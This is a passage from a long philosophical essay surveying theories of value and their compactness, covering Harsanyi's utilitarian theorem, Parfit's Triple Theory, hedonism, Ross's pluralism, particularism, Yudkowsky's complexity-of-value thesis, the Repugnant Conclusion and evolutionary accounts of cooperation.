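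Two coin flips show why the value of Y must be a sum. Each outcome is a pair of utilities, with Ann's first and Bob's second. The "together" flip gives (4, 7) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The "separate" flip gives (4, 0) on heads and (0, 7) on tails. Either flip gives Ann an even chance of 4 or 0 and Bob an even chance of 7 or 0, so the flips are equally good for each person and, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall. By social rationality, the value of a flip is the average of the values of its two outcomes. If (0, 0) has a value of zero, the value of (4, 7) must therefore equal the sum of the values of (4, 0) and (0, 7).

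We still need the value of (4, 0). Bob gets 0 there, so we can compare it with gambles in which he also gets 0 and only Ann's utility varies. For Ann, 4 is as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of 10 and a 60% chance of 0, so (4, 0) is worth 40% of (10, 0). The same reasoning works for any other utility of Ann's, so overall value rises in proportion to her utility. Her weight is the rate at which it rises, and we can find Bob's weight in the same way.

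### Who sets the weights?

The table shows how the three plans, and a coin flip between X and Z, score with different weights.

| Plan | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Equal weights | Ann's weight doubled | Bob's weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Coin flip between X and Z | 5 on average | 5 on average | 10 | 15 | 15 |

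Plan Y is best if Ann and Bob have equal weight, Z if Ann counts double, and X if Bob counts double. Y is best only if Ann's weight is between three quarters and seven sixths of Bob's. The premises allow any positive weights, so people who accept every premise can still support different plans.

It isn't even clear what equal weights would be. If we measured Ann's utility from 0 to 20 and halved her weight, every plan would score the same as before. To treat Ann and Bob equally, we need to know whether the difference between her worst and best outcomes is as large as the difference between his, and we can't learn that from their rankings of gambles.

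Harsanyi answered by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she follows the axioms, she will rank the plans by average utility and choose Y, which averages 5.5, while X and Z each average 5. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that this result needs no additional ethical postulate.

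That claim seems too strong. The observer has to compare being Ann with being Bob, so she needs the missing comparisons. Harsanyi thought we could often make them by ordinary inductive reasoning, since we would have no reason to suppose that two people who are alike in every observable way get different amounts of satisfaction from the same things. This is plausible for people who are much alike, but it helps less with people whose tastes and temperaments differ.

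The observer's method of choosing is also disputed. The American philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, but argued that people who didn't know their place in society would judge each plan by the worst position they might end up in. If a fourth plan gave Ann and Bob 5 each, Harsanyi's observer would still choose Y, while someone following Rawls's rule would choose the equal plan.

### Fairness and disagreement about the facts

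Suppose the town can't carry out Y. With equal weights, X and Z score 10 each, and so does a coin flip between them. Many people think the flip would be fairer than choosing X, because it would give Ann a chance. The American economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. If he was right, the social ranking violates the independence axiom, which implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is no better than either.

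Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, defended the closely related sure-thing principle as a compelling requirement for serious policy decisions. If a town flips a coin to choose between X and Z, it will end up with one of them, and neither is better than X, so it is hard to see how flipping the coin could be better than choosing X.

Perhaps the coin flip added fair treatment. A defender of the theorem can accept this and describe the outcomes in more detail, so that losing a fair toss is a different outcome for Ann from having the council pick Bob's favourite, X. If unfair treatment is bad for her, her utility is lower when the council picks X outright, and the flip can be better overall without violating any axiom. But unfairness might also be bad without being bad for anyone. Then two prospects could be equally good for each person while one was better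 overall, which contradicts the Pareto principle. Fairness would be a separate value that the sum of utilities leaves out.

The Pareto principle has another problem when people disagree about the facts. Suppose a new plan will lead to X or Z, depending on whether the river floods. Ann is 80% sure the result will be Z, and Bob is 80% sure it will be X. Each expects a utility of 8 from the plan, so both prefer it to Y, and under the Pareto principle the town should prefer it too. But if their utilities are weighted equally, X and Z are both worse than Y, so the plan is certain to turn out worse than Y.

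Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from risk, where everyone uses the same probabilities, to uncertainty, where people may have their own. One remedy is to ignore preferences based on mistaken beliefs. Harsanyi suggested in 1955 that readers could replace people's actual preferences with those they would have if they were perfectly informed and logical. The theorem would then assume that people, once idealised, agree about the facts, which is easier to defend than assuming that they agree about values.

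### Does the sum measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of utilities, but they deny that it is therefore a sum of welfare. A person's utilities represent how gambles rank for that person, and welfare may have a different scale.

Suppose each person's welfare is the square of their utility, divided by ten. Utilities of 4, 7 and 10 then correspond to welfare of 1.6, 4.9 and 10. The plans keep the same order for Ann and for Bob, but total welfare is 10 in X and Z and only 6.5 in Y. A utilitarian who maximises total welfare would reject Y, even though it has the highest sum of utilities. Someone who still preferred Y would be closer to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

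Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the objection assumes welfare already had a precise scale of its own. Before decision theory, she argues, people could say that one outcome was better for Ann than another, but the meaning of words like "well-being" did not determine how to measure the difference. Harsanyi gave a vague term one precise meaning and then asked whether utilitarianism, in that sense, was true, so he did not confuse two quantities.

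Greaves's reply works well if a person's welfare includes things as different as friendship, knowledge and health, since it is hard to see what other scale would cover them all. It is less convincing against a hedonist, who may think that the intensity and duration of pleasures provide a scale that does not depend on gambles.

The theorem simplifies only one part of ethics, which is how to combine people's utilities. We add them, however complicated each person's utility function may be. Two people could accept the theorem and agree on the weights, but disagree completely about what makes a person's life go well.

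### Parfit's Triple Theory

Utilitarianism also has rivals that are about as compact. Kantians ask whether everyone could will the principles a person acts on. Contractualists ask whether people could justify their principles to one another. If these theories give different verdicts, and careful people keep defending all of them, ethics might have several compact theories without a convergent core.

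The British philosopher Derek Parfit tried to remove this difficulty in *On What Matters* (2011). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, his central argument is that the best versions of three theories agree about which acts are wrong. Each theory tells everyone to follow certain principles:

- **Kantian:** the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
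- **Contractualist:** the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This formula comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon.
- **Rule consequentialist:** the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

Parfit argued that the same principles satisfy all three descriptions. His Triple Theory holds that an act is wrong when those principles forbid it.

In one of Parfit's examples, one person is stranded on a rock and five people are stranded on another, and a lifeboat can reach only one of the rocks in time. The principle that makes things go best tells the rescuer to save the five, and the five could clearly choose it. Parfit thought that the person on her own could rationally choose it too, because her reason to want five people to live is strong enough, even though she also has a strong reason to save herself. The five could not rationally choose a principle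 that saved her instead, since both self-interest and concern for others count against it. Saving the five is therefore the only principle that everyone could rationally choose.

Parfit generalised this reasoning. Everyone has impartial reasons to choose the principles that make things go best, and he argued that nobody's self-interested reasons decisively outweigh them. Sidgwick's egoist would deny this, because she thinks the person on her own must choose to save herself. Parfit's argument therefore depends on a view about the dualism of practical reason, that it is often rational to choose either self-interest or the general good when they conflict.

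Parfit brought in contractualism by arguing that any alternative to the best principles would face strong objections from some people, and that these would outweigh anyone's objections to the best principles. If so, nobody could reasonably reject the best principles.

Scanlon resisted this merger in his commentary "How I Am Not a Kantian". His formula is about which principles a person could reasonably reject, which is not the same as which she could rationally accept. It might be rational for the person on the rock to give up her life for five strangers, and yet reasonable for her to reject a principle that required it.

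Scanlon's original contractualism also compares objections one person at a time. He imagined a worker who suffers painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room and can be freed only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. He held that the viewers' small disappointments don't add up to an objection stronger than the worker's, however many viewers there are. Parfit wanted to drop this restriction on combining objections. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) claims only that Scanlon's and Kant's formulas would each support rule consequentialism after certain revisions.

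Susan Wolf, in her commentary "Hiking the Range", objected that the traditions protect different things, and that we lose something if we treat them as one. Kantians, for instance, emphasise a person's autonomy, her right to control her own life. Someone might rationally prefer a principle that forbids others to kill her to save several people, even if a more permissive principle would save more lives. A follower of Parfit can answer that if autonomy matters this much, things go better when people respect it, and the best principles will protect it.

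This answer preserves the agreement by including autonomy in what counts as best. The Times Higher Education review *On What Matters, Volumes I and II* criticizes the phrase "things would go best" for hiding many important disputes about value. A hedonist and a defender of autonomy could both accept the Triple Theory and still disagree about which principles it supports. The theory fits in a sentence because it leaves open what makes outcomes good and much of what makes choices rational.

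The agreement between the three theories would be better evidence of a common core if Parfit had found it without revising them. He had independent reasons for many of his revisions, since Kant's own formula has some very implausible implications. But according to the same review, Parfit conceded that the three parts might sometimes conflict and took this to show that they needed more revision. If each conflict is treated as a reason to revise the theories, their eventual agreement isn't strong evidence that they were already about the same thing.

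The Triple Theory also leaves out act consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever would have the best results in each case. Suppose a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use his organs to save five. An act consequentialist has to approve if the results would be best. A rule consequentialist can object that things would go worse if everyone accepted a principle permitting such killings, since nobody would trust hospitals. Sidgwick's axioms point towards act consequentialism, so his view is not among those that Parfit's argument reconciles.

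### Hedonism and the experience machine

Sidgwick's benevolence, Harsanyi's sum and Parfit's best principles all need an account of what is good. The shortest is hedonism. Combined with the instruction to maximise total pleasure minus total pain, it determines which options are right in every choice once the facts are known. If hedonism is true, everything else on Frankena's list matters only as a source of pleasure.

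Sidgwick was a hedonist, but he rejected Mill's argument that people desire nothing except happiness, because he thought they plainly desire other things. He argued instead that knowledge, beauty and virtue seem worthless on reflection if they make no difference to any conscious life, and that people tend to praise such things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. This argument is weaker than it looks, because knowledge might be valuable only when somebody has it and still be valuable for more than the pleasure it gives.

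Hedonism is also less simple if pleasure isn't a single thing. Taking a hot bath and solving a hard problem are both pleasant, but they don't obviously share a feeling. If they share only the fact that the person likes them, the theory amounts to "give people experiences they like", which is the kind of pointer Yudkowsky set aside.

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted, such as writing a great novel or falling in love, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in the machine. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. The usual explanation is that they care about actually doing things and knowing people, as well as about how their lives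 feel. If they are right to care, hedonism is false, and so is any other theory on which a person's welfare depends only on her mental states.

Defenders of hedonism reply that the popular answer is unreliable. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias explains it best. People irrationally prefer things to stay as they are, and Nozick's question is whether they would leave the life they know.

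The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. If people simply preferred reality, most should have chosen to leave, but about half chose to stay. Weijers argued in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014) that such reversed scenarios are biased too, and tried to design a fairer test. He asked people what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) conclude that the vast majority in favour of reality disappears with cleaner scenarios.

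These experiments make it much harder to refute hedonism by pointing to what nearly everyone would choose, but they give less support to hedonism itself. If only experiences mattered, De Brigard's students would have had no reason to leave the machine unless they expected a more pleasant life outside, yet about half chose to leave even when he told them nothing about that life. Those who stayed may have done so because they were attached to the people and projects they already knew, not because they were hedonists.

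A hedonist could say that those who left were also biased, perhaps because a preference for reality is usually useful and people keep it even where it isn't. But she also relies on intuitions when she claims that pleasure is good and that nothing else is. The second claim does badly on the fourth of Sidgwick's tests for which intuitions deserve trust, because many people who have thought about it as carefully as he did deny it.

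## The view that values are many and irreducible

Many philosophers who reject hedonism are pluralists. They hold that several duties or goods are basic, that none derives from the others, and that no formula settles every conflict between them.

### Ross's list of duties

The best-known list of basic duties comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*:

- **Fidelity:** keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie.
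- **Reparation:** making up for wrongs one has done.
- **Gratitude:** returning services that others have done for one.
- **Justice:** bringing people's happiness into line with their merit.
- **Beneficence:** making other people better off.
- **Self-improvement:** increasing one's own virtue or knowledge.
- **Non-maleficence:** not injuring others.

Ross called these prima facie duties. Each one counts in favour of an act, and would make the act our duty if nothing counted against it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you could help the victims of an accident. You have a duty of fidelity to keep your promise and a duty of beneficence to help. Ross thought you should help, because the duty to relieve distress is more pressing in this case.

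Ross's list of basic duties explains much of ordinary morality. On his account, lying is usually wrong because it injures the listener and breaks an implicit promise to tell the truth. People should obey the law partly out of gratitude for its benefits, partly because they implicitly promise to obey by staying in the country, and partly because good laws make people better off. Ross shortened the list by tracing justice, beneficence and self-improvement to one duty to produce as much good as possible, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties. But he was a pluralist about the good as well as the right, as Skelton notes in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* (2024). The goods he recognised were virtue, knowledge, pleasure (with some limits) and happiness in proportion to virtue.

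Ross argued that the duty to produce good cannot replace the duty to keep promises. He imagined that keeping a promise would give one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would give someone else 1,001. He thought only a much larger gain would justify breaking it. A utilitarian can answer that broken promises also damage trust. Ross replied that we can raise the benefit of breaking the promise to offset this. Suppose keeping it adds 30 units by strengthening trust and breaking it subtracts 20 by weakening trust. If the benefit of breaking it rises to 1,051 units, breaking it is again one unit better overall (1,031 against 1,030), so the utilitarian must again recommend it. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together. If one broke a promise to the other, nobody else's trust would suffer, but Ross thought the promise would still bind him.

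These cases are a serious problem for act consequentialism but much less of one for rule consequentialism, because things would go badly if everyone accepted a principle that let people break promises for any gain, however small. The philosopher Brad Hooker has argued that the best rules would look much like Ross's duties, in which case one principle could lie behind the whole list. Ross would object that this is the wrong explanation, because when we keep a promise, we think about having made it, and that seems reason enough. His objection assumes that ordinary people correctly judge why acts are right as well as which acts are right.

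Ross's view is not compact, mainly because it has no rule for weighing the duties. He thought that not harming people is generally more pressing than helping them, and that promises and debts usually come before general beneficence. But he saw no general rule for deciding how much good would justify breaking a promise. He compared such a decision to judging a poem, where we may know that one quality adds to its beauty and another detracts, but can't deduce how beautiful the whole is. He also compared duties to forces, which together determine how a body moves. But physics has a rule for adding forces, and Bayes' rule combines evidence in a comparable way.

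Ross replied that his opponents have the same difficulty. Someone who aims to produce the most good must still compare knowledge with pleasure, and has no formula for that. This is a fair reply to G. E. Moore, who believed in several goods, but not to a hedonist, who believes in only one.

### Conflicts that leave a loss

Ross noticed that a person who rightly breaks a promise still feels some compunction and thinks she should make it up to the person she let down. Two later British philosophers, Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, gave this observation much more weight. Berlin's main claim in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* is that some of the greatest goods cannot exist together. For example, a society may have to restrict liberty to feed the hungry. He thought that a world with every good thing in full was incoherent as well as unattainable, and that any choice between such goods may therefore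 involve an irreparable loss.

Williams's "Ethical Consistency" (1965) contrasts moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs. If you believe both that your train leaves at noon and that it leaves at one, and then find out that it leaves at one, you drop the other belief and have no reason to regret giving it up. But when two desires conflict, you can satisfy one and still regret not satisfying the other. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires. He discussed Agamemnon, who kills his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon's agony afterwards need not come from doubt about whether he chose the better course.

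Williams also thought that such conflicts require a change in the logic of "ought". Suppose you have promised to visit two friends on the same evening, in different towns. You ought to visit the first and you ought to visit the second. A rule called agglomeration implies that you ought to visit both. But "ought" implies "can", and you can't visit both, so Williams rejected agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that moral conflicts are possible but considers this solution too crude. If you ought to buy bread and ought to buy milk, it seems to follow that you ought to buy both. He would keep the rule for cases where a person can do both.

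Regret doesn't prove that values are plural. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should feel regret about a reason that a stronger one has defeated. Someone who can save only one of two drowning strangers will also grieve for the other, although the same value was at stake in both. The argument from regret works better when a person gives up one of her own goods for another. Someone who forgoes a small pleasure for a larger one of the same kind has little to regret, but someone who gives up a career in music to look after her father may be sure that she chose rightly and still miss something that her time with him couldn't supply. Her regret is good evidence that the two goods differ in kind, though there might still be a short formula for trading one against the other.

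### Judgement without principles

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Bernard Williams* says he sometimes accepted the label "particularist". Particularists deny that good moral judgement depends on a stock of principles, even ones as flexible as Ross's.

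John McDowell defended a similar view in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He argued that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires in each situation. If she tried to write this down as a set of rules, anyone who applied them mechanically would sooner or later get a case wrong. McDowell argued that her judgements could still be rational, because even arithmetic relies on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. He borrowed an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learning to add 2 writes the series correctly up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. We can explain the rule again, but he may misunderstand the explanation too.

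This is a good reason not to demand rules that need no judgement to apply. But "add 2" takes judgement to apply in this sense and is still as compact as a rule can be, so the example doesn't show that kindness has no short rule.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, gave a different argument in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). If you have borrowed a book from someone, that is normally a reason to return it. But if you learn that he stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you have no reason to give it back to him, not just a weak reason that others outweigh. The pleasure an act would give someone usually counts in its favour, but it may even count against the act if it would come from watching a person suffer. Dancy concluded that a feature's moral effect depends on its context, a view he called holism. If he is right, even Ross's principles are false, because Ross thought that having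 made a promise always counts in favour of keeping it.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that principles can take account of context. For example, the principle "Pleasure counts in favour of an act, unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" makes the effect of pleasure depend on context. So holism, even if true, doesn't imply that there are no principles.

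One of Dancy's own examples helps their case by showing that reasoning about facts can be both holistic and compact. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Bayes' rule accounts for both cases. Without the drug, a red appearance is more probable if the thing is red, and with the drug it is more probable if the thing is blue. The same appearance therefore supports different conclusions, although the rule stays the same.

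Dancy can reply that in ethics the list of exceptions never ends. That may be true, but examples of a feature counting for an act in one case and against it in another don't establish it. We would have to see whether the exceptions have anything in common. They seem to in the case of the stolen book, since a lender who had no right to the book has no claim to get it back. Critics of particularism also argue that nobody could learn to use moral words if their correct use followed no pattern.

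### The complexity thesis

Yudkowsky defends a form of pluralism in terms of information. His complexity thesis has three parts: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility.

He uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He imagines someone trying to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine. The machine first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The person explains that friendships should be real, and the machine asks what makes a friendship good. Each of the person's answers adds something that the earlier ones did not contain.

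The number of questions the machine must ask depends partly on what it already understands. A human listener would have ruled out the tiny programs after one or two hints, just as people learn "green" without considering "grue". The example is therefore strong evidence that worthwhile happiness is hard to explain to a listener with none of our concepts, but weaker evidence that a person couldn't state the principles briefly to someone who shares those concepts.

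Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce values to a simple principle will fail. Yudkowsky expects them to fail because most strings don't compress, but that fact has little bearing on values unless values resemble randomly chosen strings. Planetary positions don't resemble random strings because their causes produce a pattern. Values also have causes, so they may have a pattern too.

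The long history of failed moral theories is better evidence that values are many and irreducible. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an all-powerful genie that enforces any moral theory exactly as stated. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it rewires people to want only to lie on the ground. But nobody has written a long theory that would give acceptable results either, so these failures are not clearly due to the theories' simplicity.

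Yudkowsky's essay *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) offers a useful test for proposed reductions. Suppose someone claims that complexity is the only thing of value. When asked about a mother's love for her daughter, he answers that maximising complexity would encourage it, because family relationships are complex. He has defended complexity by pointing out that it leads to love, which suggests that he values love itself. To reduce love to complexity, he would have to say that a mother's love matters only because it is complex and would matter less if it were simpler.

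The essay also argues that a mother doesn't derive her love from any principle. That is surely true, but a principle could still explain why her love is good, just as Newton's laws help explain why people's movements succeed in catching a ball, even though people don't derive those movements from the laws.

### How selection produced many drives

Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary argument for the complexity of human values in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection favours genes only to the extent that they leave more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who want many other things. People who wanted only to spread their genes would eat because they believed food helps them reproduce, not because they liked the taste, and would have no interest in sex with contraception.

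An animal that desired only to reproduce would need to know what promotes reproduction. A fox cannot work out that eating fat in the autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in the spring. But selection could favour foxes that enjoyed eating fat, and in the same way it attached rewards to building nests, driving off rivals, helping siblings and forming alliances. When our ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, they used this ability to get what they already enjoyed. Biologists developed the concept of genetic fitness only in the last century or so, much too late for selection to build a desire for it into human brains. On this account, selection's single criterion left people with "a thousand shards of desire", which they still pursue even when doing so does not help spread their genes.

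This is a much better argument than counting strings, because it starts from how human motives arose. It explains why people don't all want one thing, and why they still care about sex and sugar after learning what evolutionary purpose these served. Whether it refutes hedonism is less clear. Because the argument is about rewards, a hedonist can say that food, nests and alliances all became attractive by producing the same thing, pleasure. She would then need to explain why so many people want real friends and not only the experience of having them.

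Even if the drives are separate, people might not want to keep them all. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, points out that the evolutionary story explains our apparent values, but we may care more about the ones we would endorse in reflective equilibrium. He gets bored, but sees no clear reason to turn boredom into a preference about what the future should contain. When he asks why he would dislike a future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing forever, he suspects he mostly wants to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he doesn't want to base his values on that.

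Dai is right that having a drive doesn't settle whether a person should endorse it, since most people would happily lose a craving for cigarettes. But Dai also finds it unclear, after enough thought, why he should keep his sympathy for other people, and few would share that doubt. The outcome seems to depend largely on a person's initial attitude to simplicity. Someone who wants simple values will drop the commitments that don't fit, while someone who distrusts simplification will protect them, and both may reach an equilibrium. The usual preference for simpler hypotheses can't decide between them because it concerns which hypotheses are likely to be true, and wants aren't hypotheses.

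### How far fragility extends

Fragility is the claim that a small error in specifying values can destroy most of the value. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent acting on 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve 0% of the value, not 95%. If the specification left out the requirement that someone be conscious, a very powerful agent might fill the universe with busy, successful creatures that felt nothing. If it left out our dislike of repetition, the agent might replay one perfect experience forever.

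Something can be complex without being fragile. A photograph contains a lot of information, but we can still recognise the people in it after 5% of the pixels are lost. In Yudkowsky's examples, the missing part is something on which almost everything else depends, and most small errors might do less damage.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has looked for a more general argument. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary cases, because people developed both to fit the same intuitions, and then diverge about extreme ones. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share several stations before they separate. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity but would do very different things with unlimited power.

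Carlsmith worries that this argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky regards as nearly worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each find the other's ideal future empty. If small differences in values are always disastrous, then most people are "paperclippers" to one another, a term from a stock AI safety example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. People might avoid this if reflection led them to the same values, but Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

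He himself expects that many people would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips, which suggests that value is less fragile than the general argument implies. But the worry affects how closely values would have to converge. Two people with very similar values could run a town together without much trouble, but if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, they might still disagree almost completely about the best use of a galaxy.

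### Commitments that cannot all be true

Ross's duties can favor different acts without contradicting each other, because each is only one consideration among several. In population ethics, which concerns how good it is for different numbers of people to exist, some widely held commitments do contradict each other. The best-known case is the Mere Addition Paradox, which Derek Parfit presented in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

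Suppose there are ten people, each with welfare of 100, on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living. Add ten people at level 20, without affecting the first ten. Their lives are worth living and nobody is worse off, so this doesn't seem to make things worse. Next, replace this population with twenty people at level 65. Average welfare rises from 60 to 65 and the inequality disappears, so this seems better. We can then repeat both steps, each time adding as many people as already exist, at a fifth of their level.

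| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 65 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 1,690 |
| 5 | 320 | 12 | 3,713 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 1.3 | 13,786 |

If no step makes things worse and every second step makes them better, the last population seems better than the first. After enough rounds, we reach a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and we have to call it better than ten people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people find it very hard to accept.

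Each response to this argument has a drawback. We could judge populations by their average welfare, so that adding the ten people at level 20 makes things worse. But then, if everyone were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement. We could deny that "better than" is transitive, but then we could no longer rank outcomes consistently. Or we could hold that the populations before and after the addition are only roughly comparable, so that "not worse" doesn't mean "at least as good". That blocks the argument but leaves some choices unresolved.

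The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius made the problem harder to escape by proving that no ranking of populations meets several much weaker conditions. One of his theorems uses five, which are roughly:

- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Non-extreme priority.** A slight gain for one person does not justify reducing a very large number of people from excellent lives to lives barely worth living.
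- **Non-elitism.** A slight loss for one well-off person can be justified if it raises enough worse-off people to almost her original level.
- **Weak non-sadism.** For some number of people with bad lives, adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many.
- **Weak quality addition.** Adding enough people with excellent lives can be at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

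Rejecting mere addition doesn't solve the problem, because it is not on the list. The total view, which ranks populations by the sum of welfare, meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, since enough lives barely worth living will outweigh any number of terrible lives. The proof assumes that a finite number of small steps leads from an excellent life to one barely worth living. Someone who thinks that some goods are infinitely better than others can deny this, but must then say which small step makes the difference.

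Pluralists can't avoid the theorem by adding more values to their list, because it applies to any ranking of populations, however complicated. We have to give up at least one of the intuitions behind its conditions. Defenders of the total view, such as Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, would give up the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. They argue that we can't imagine very large numbers and so fail to appreciate how much good a vast population contains. Tännsjö adds that a life barely worth living needn't be miserable and may be much like the lives most of us lead.

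This reply supports Dai's suggestion that reflection might remove some of the complexity in our values, since anyone who accepts it can rank all populations by adding up welfare. But the theorem doesn't determine which condition to give up. Two people could start with the same intuitions and understand the proof, and one might accept the vast population while the other concludes that some populations can't be ranked.

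## The view that evolution gave humans a common core

Arrhenius's theorem is troubling because so many people share the intuitions it shows to be inconsistent. Some philosophers and scientists think that humans share a much larger set of moral responses, because they descend from the same social ancestors and still face the same problems of living together. If so, their values might converge. Ruth and Omar came to agree about the coin because they already agreed on what counted as evidence, and a common human nature could give people a similar starting point in ethics.

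David Hume defended an early form of this view in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argued that moral judgement depends on an "internal sense or feeling, which nature has made universal in the whole species", and that people in every age had therefore admired justice, courage, friendship and fidelity. He knew that customs differ, and compared them to the Rhine and the Rhone, which rise in the same mountains and follow the same law of gravity but flow in opposite directions because the ground slopes differently.

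Hume could not explain how nature had produced this sense. Biologists and game theorists have since found several ways that natural selection can lead individuals to help others, even though it favours whatever helps an individual leave more offspring and kindness seems to help somebody else.

### Helping relatives

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. A gene that makes people help their relatives can spread if those relatives are likely enough to carry copies of it. The condition, now known as Hamilton's rule, is:

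relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Costs and benefits are measured in expected offspring. Relatedness is roughly the chance that a relative inherited the same copy of a gene from a common ancestor, which is 0.5 for a full sibling and 0.125 for a first cousin. If helping costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3, helping a sibling passes the test because 0.5 × 3 is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1. Helping a cousin fails because 0.125 × 3 is only 0.375, and it would pass only if the benefit were greater than 8.

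As with the fox's taste for fat, selection could produce much the same behaviour without anyone doing this sum, by making people fond of those they grew up with, who were usually relatives. People can feel the same affection for an adopted brother, who may be no more related to them than a stranger. Hamilton's rule does not support Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence, since it favours feelings that weaken as kinship becomes more distant.

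### Returning favours

Unrelated people can also gain by helping each other, but each may be tempted to accept help and give nothing back. Game theorists study this temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

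This can change if they expect to meet again. Let *w* be the weight each gives to the next round compared with the present one, perhaps the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose each cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever.

total from always cooperating = 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *w*)

total from cheating now = 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

Both totals are 6 when *w* is 0.5, and cooperation has the larger total at any higher weight. If *w* is 0.8, for example, cooperation is worth 15 and cheating 9. If *w* is 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4.

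The threshold depends on how people respond to cheating. Under a more forgiving rule called tit for tat, each person copies what the other did last time. Someone who cheats once and then cooperates again gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, so *w* must be at least two thirds to make this unprofitable.

In 1971 the American biologist Robert Trivers called such exchanges reciprocal altruism, and suggested that selection had shaped gratitude, guilt and moral anger to regulate them. But repeated meetings don't guarantee cooperation. If everyone always cheats, the first person to cooperate gets 0 instead of 1, so a society of cheats is stable too.

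### Dividing a cake

Reciprocity can explain why people produce something together, but not how they share it. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the American philosopher Brian Skyrms imagines two people with equal claims to a chocolate cake. Each secretly writes down the share they want. If the shares total more than the whole cake, a referee eats it. Otherwise, each person gets the share they wrote down.

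Almost everyone would claim half, but self-interest doesn't explain why. If you know that I will claim two thirds, your best response is to claim one third, and then I can't do better than two thirds. The same is true of any two claims that add up to the whole cake. Harsanyi's impartial observer doesn't explain it either, because if she cares only about how much cake to expect, every split gives her half a cake on average.

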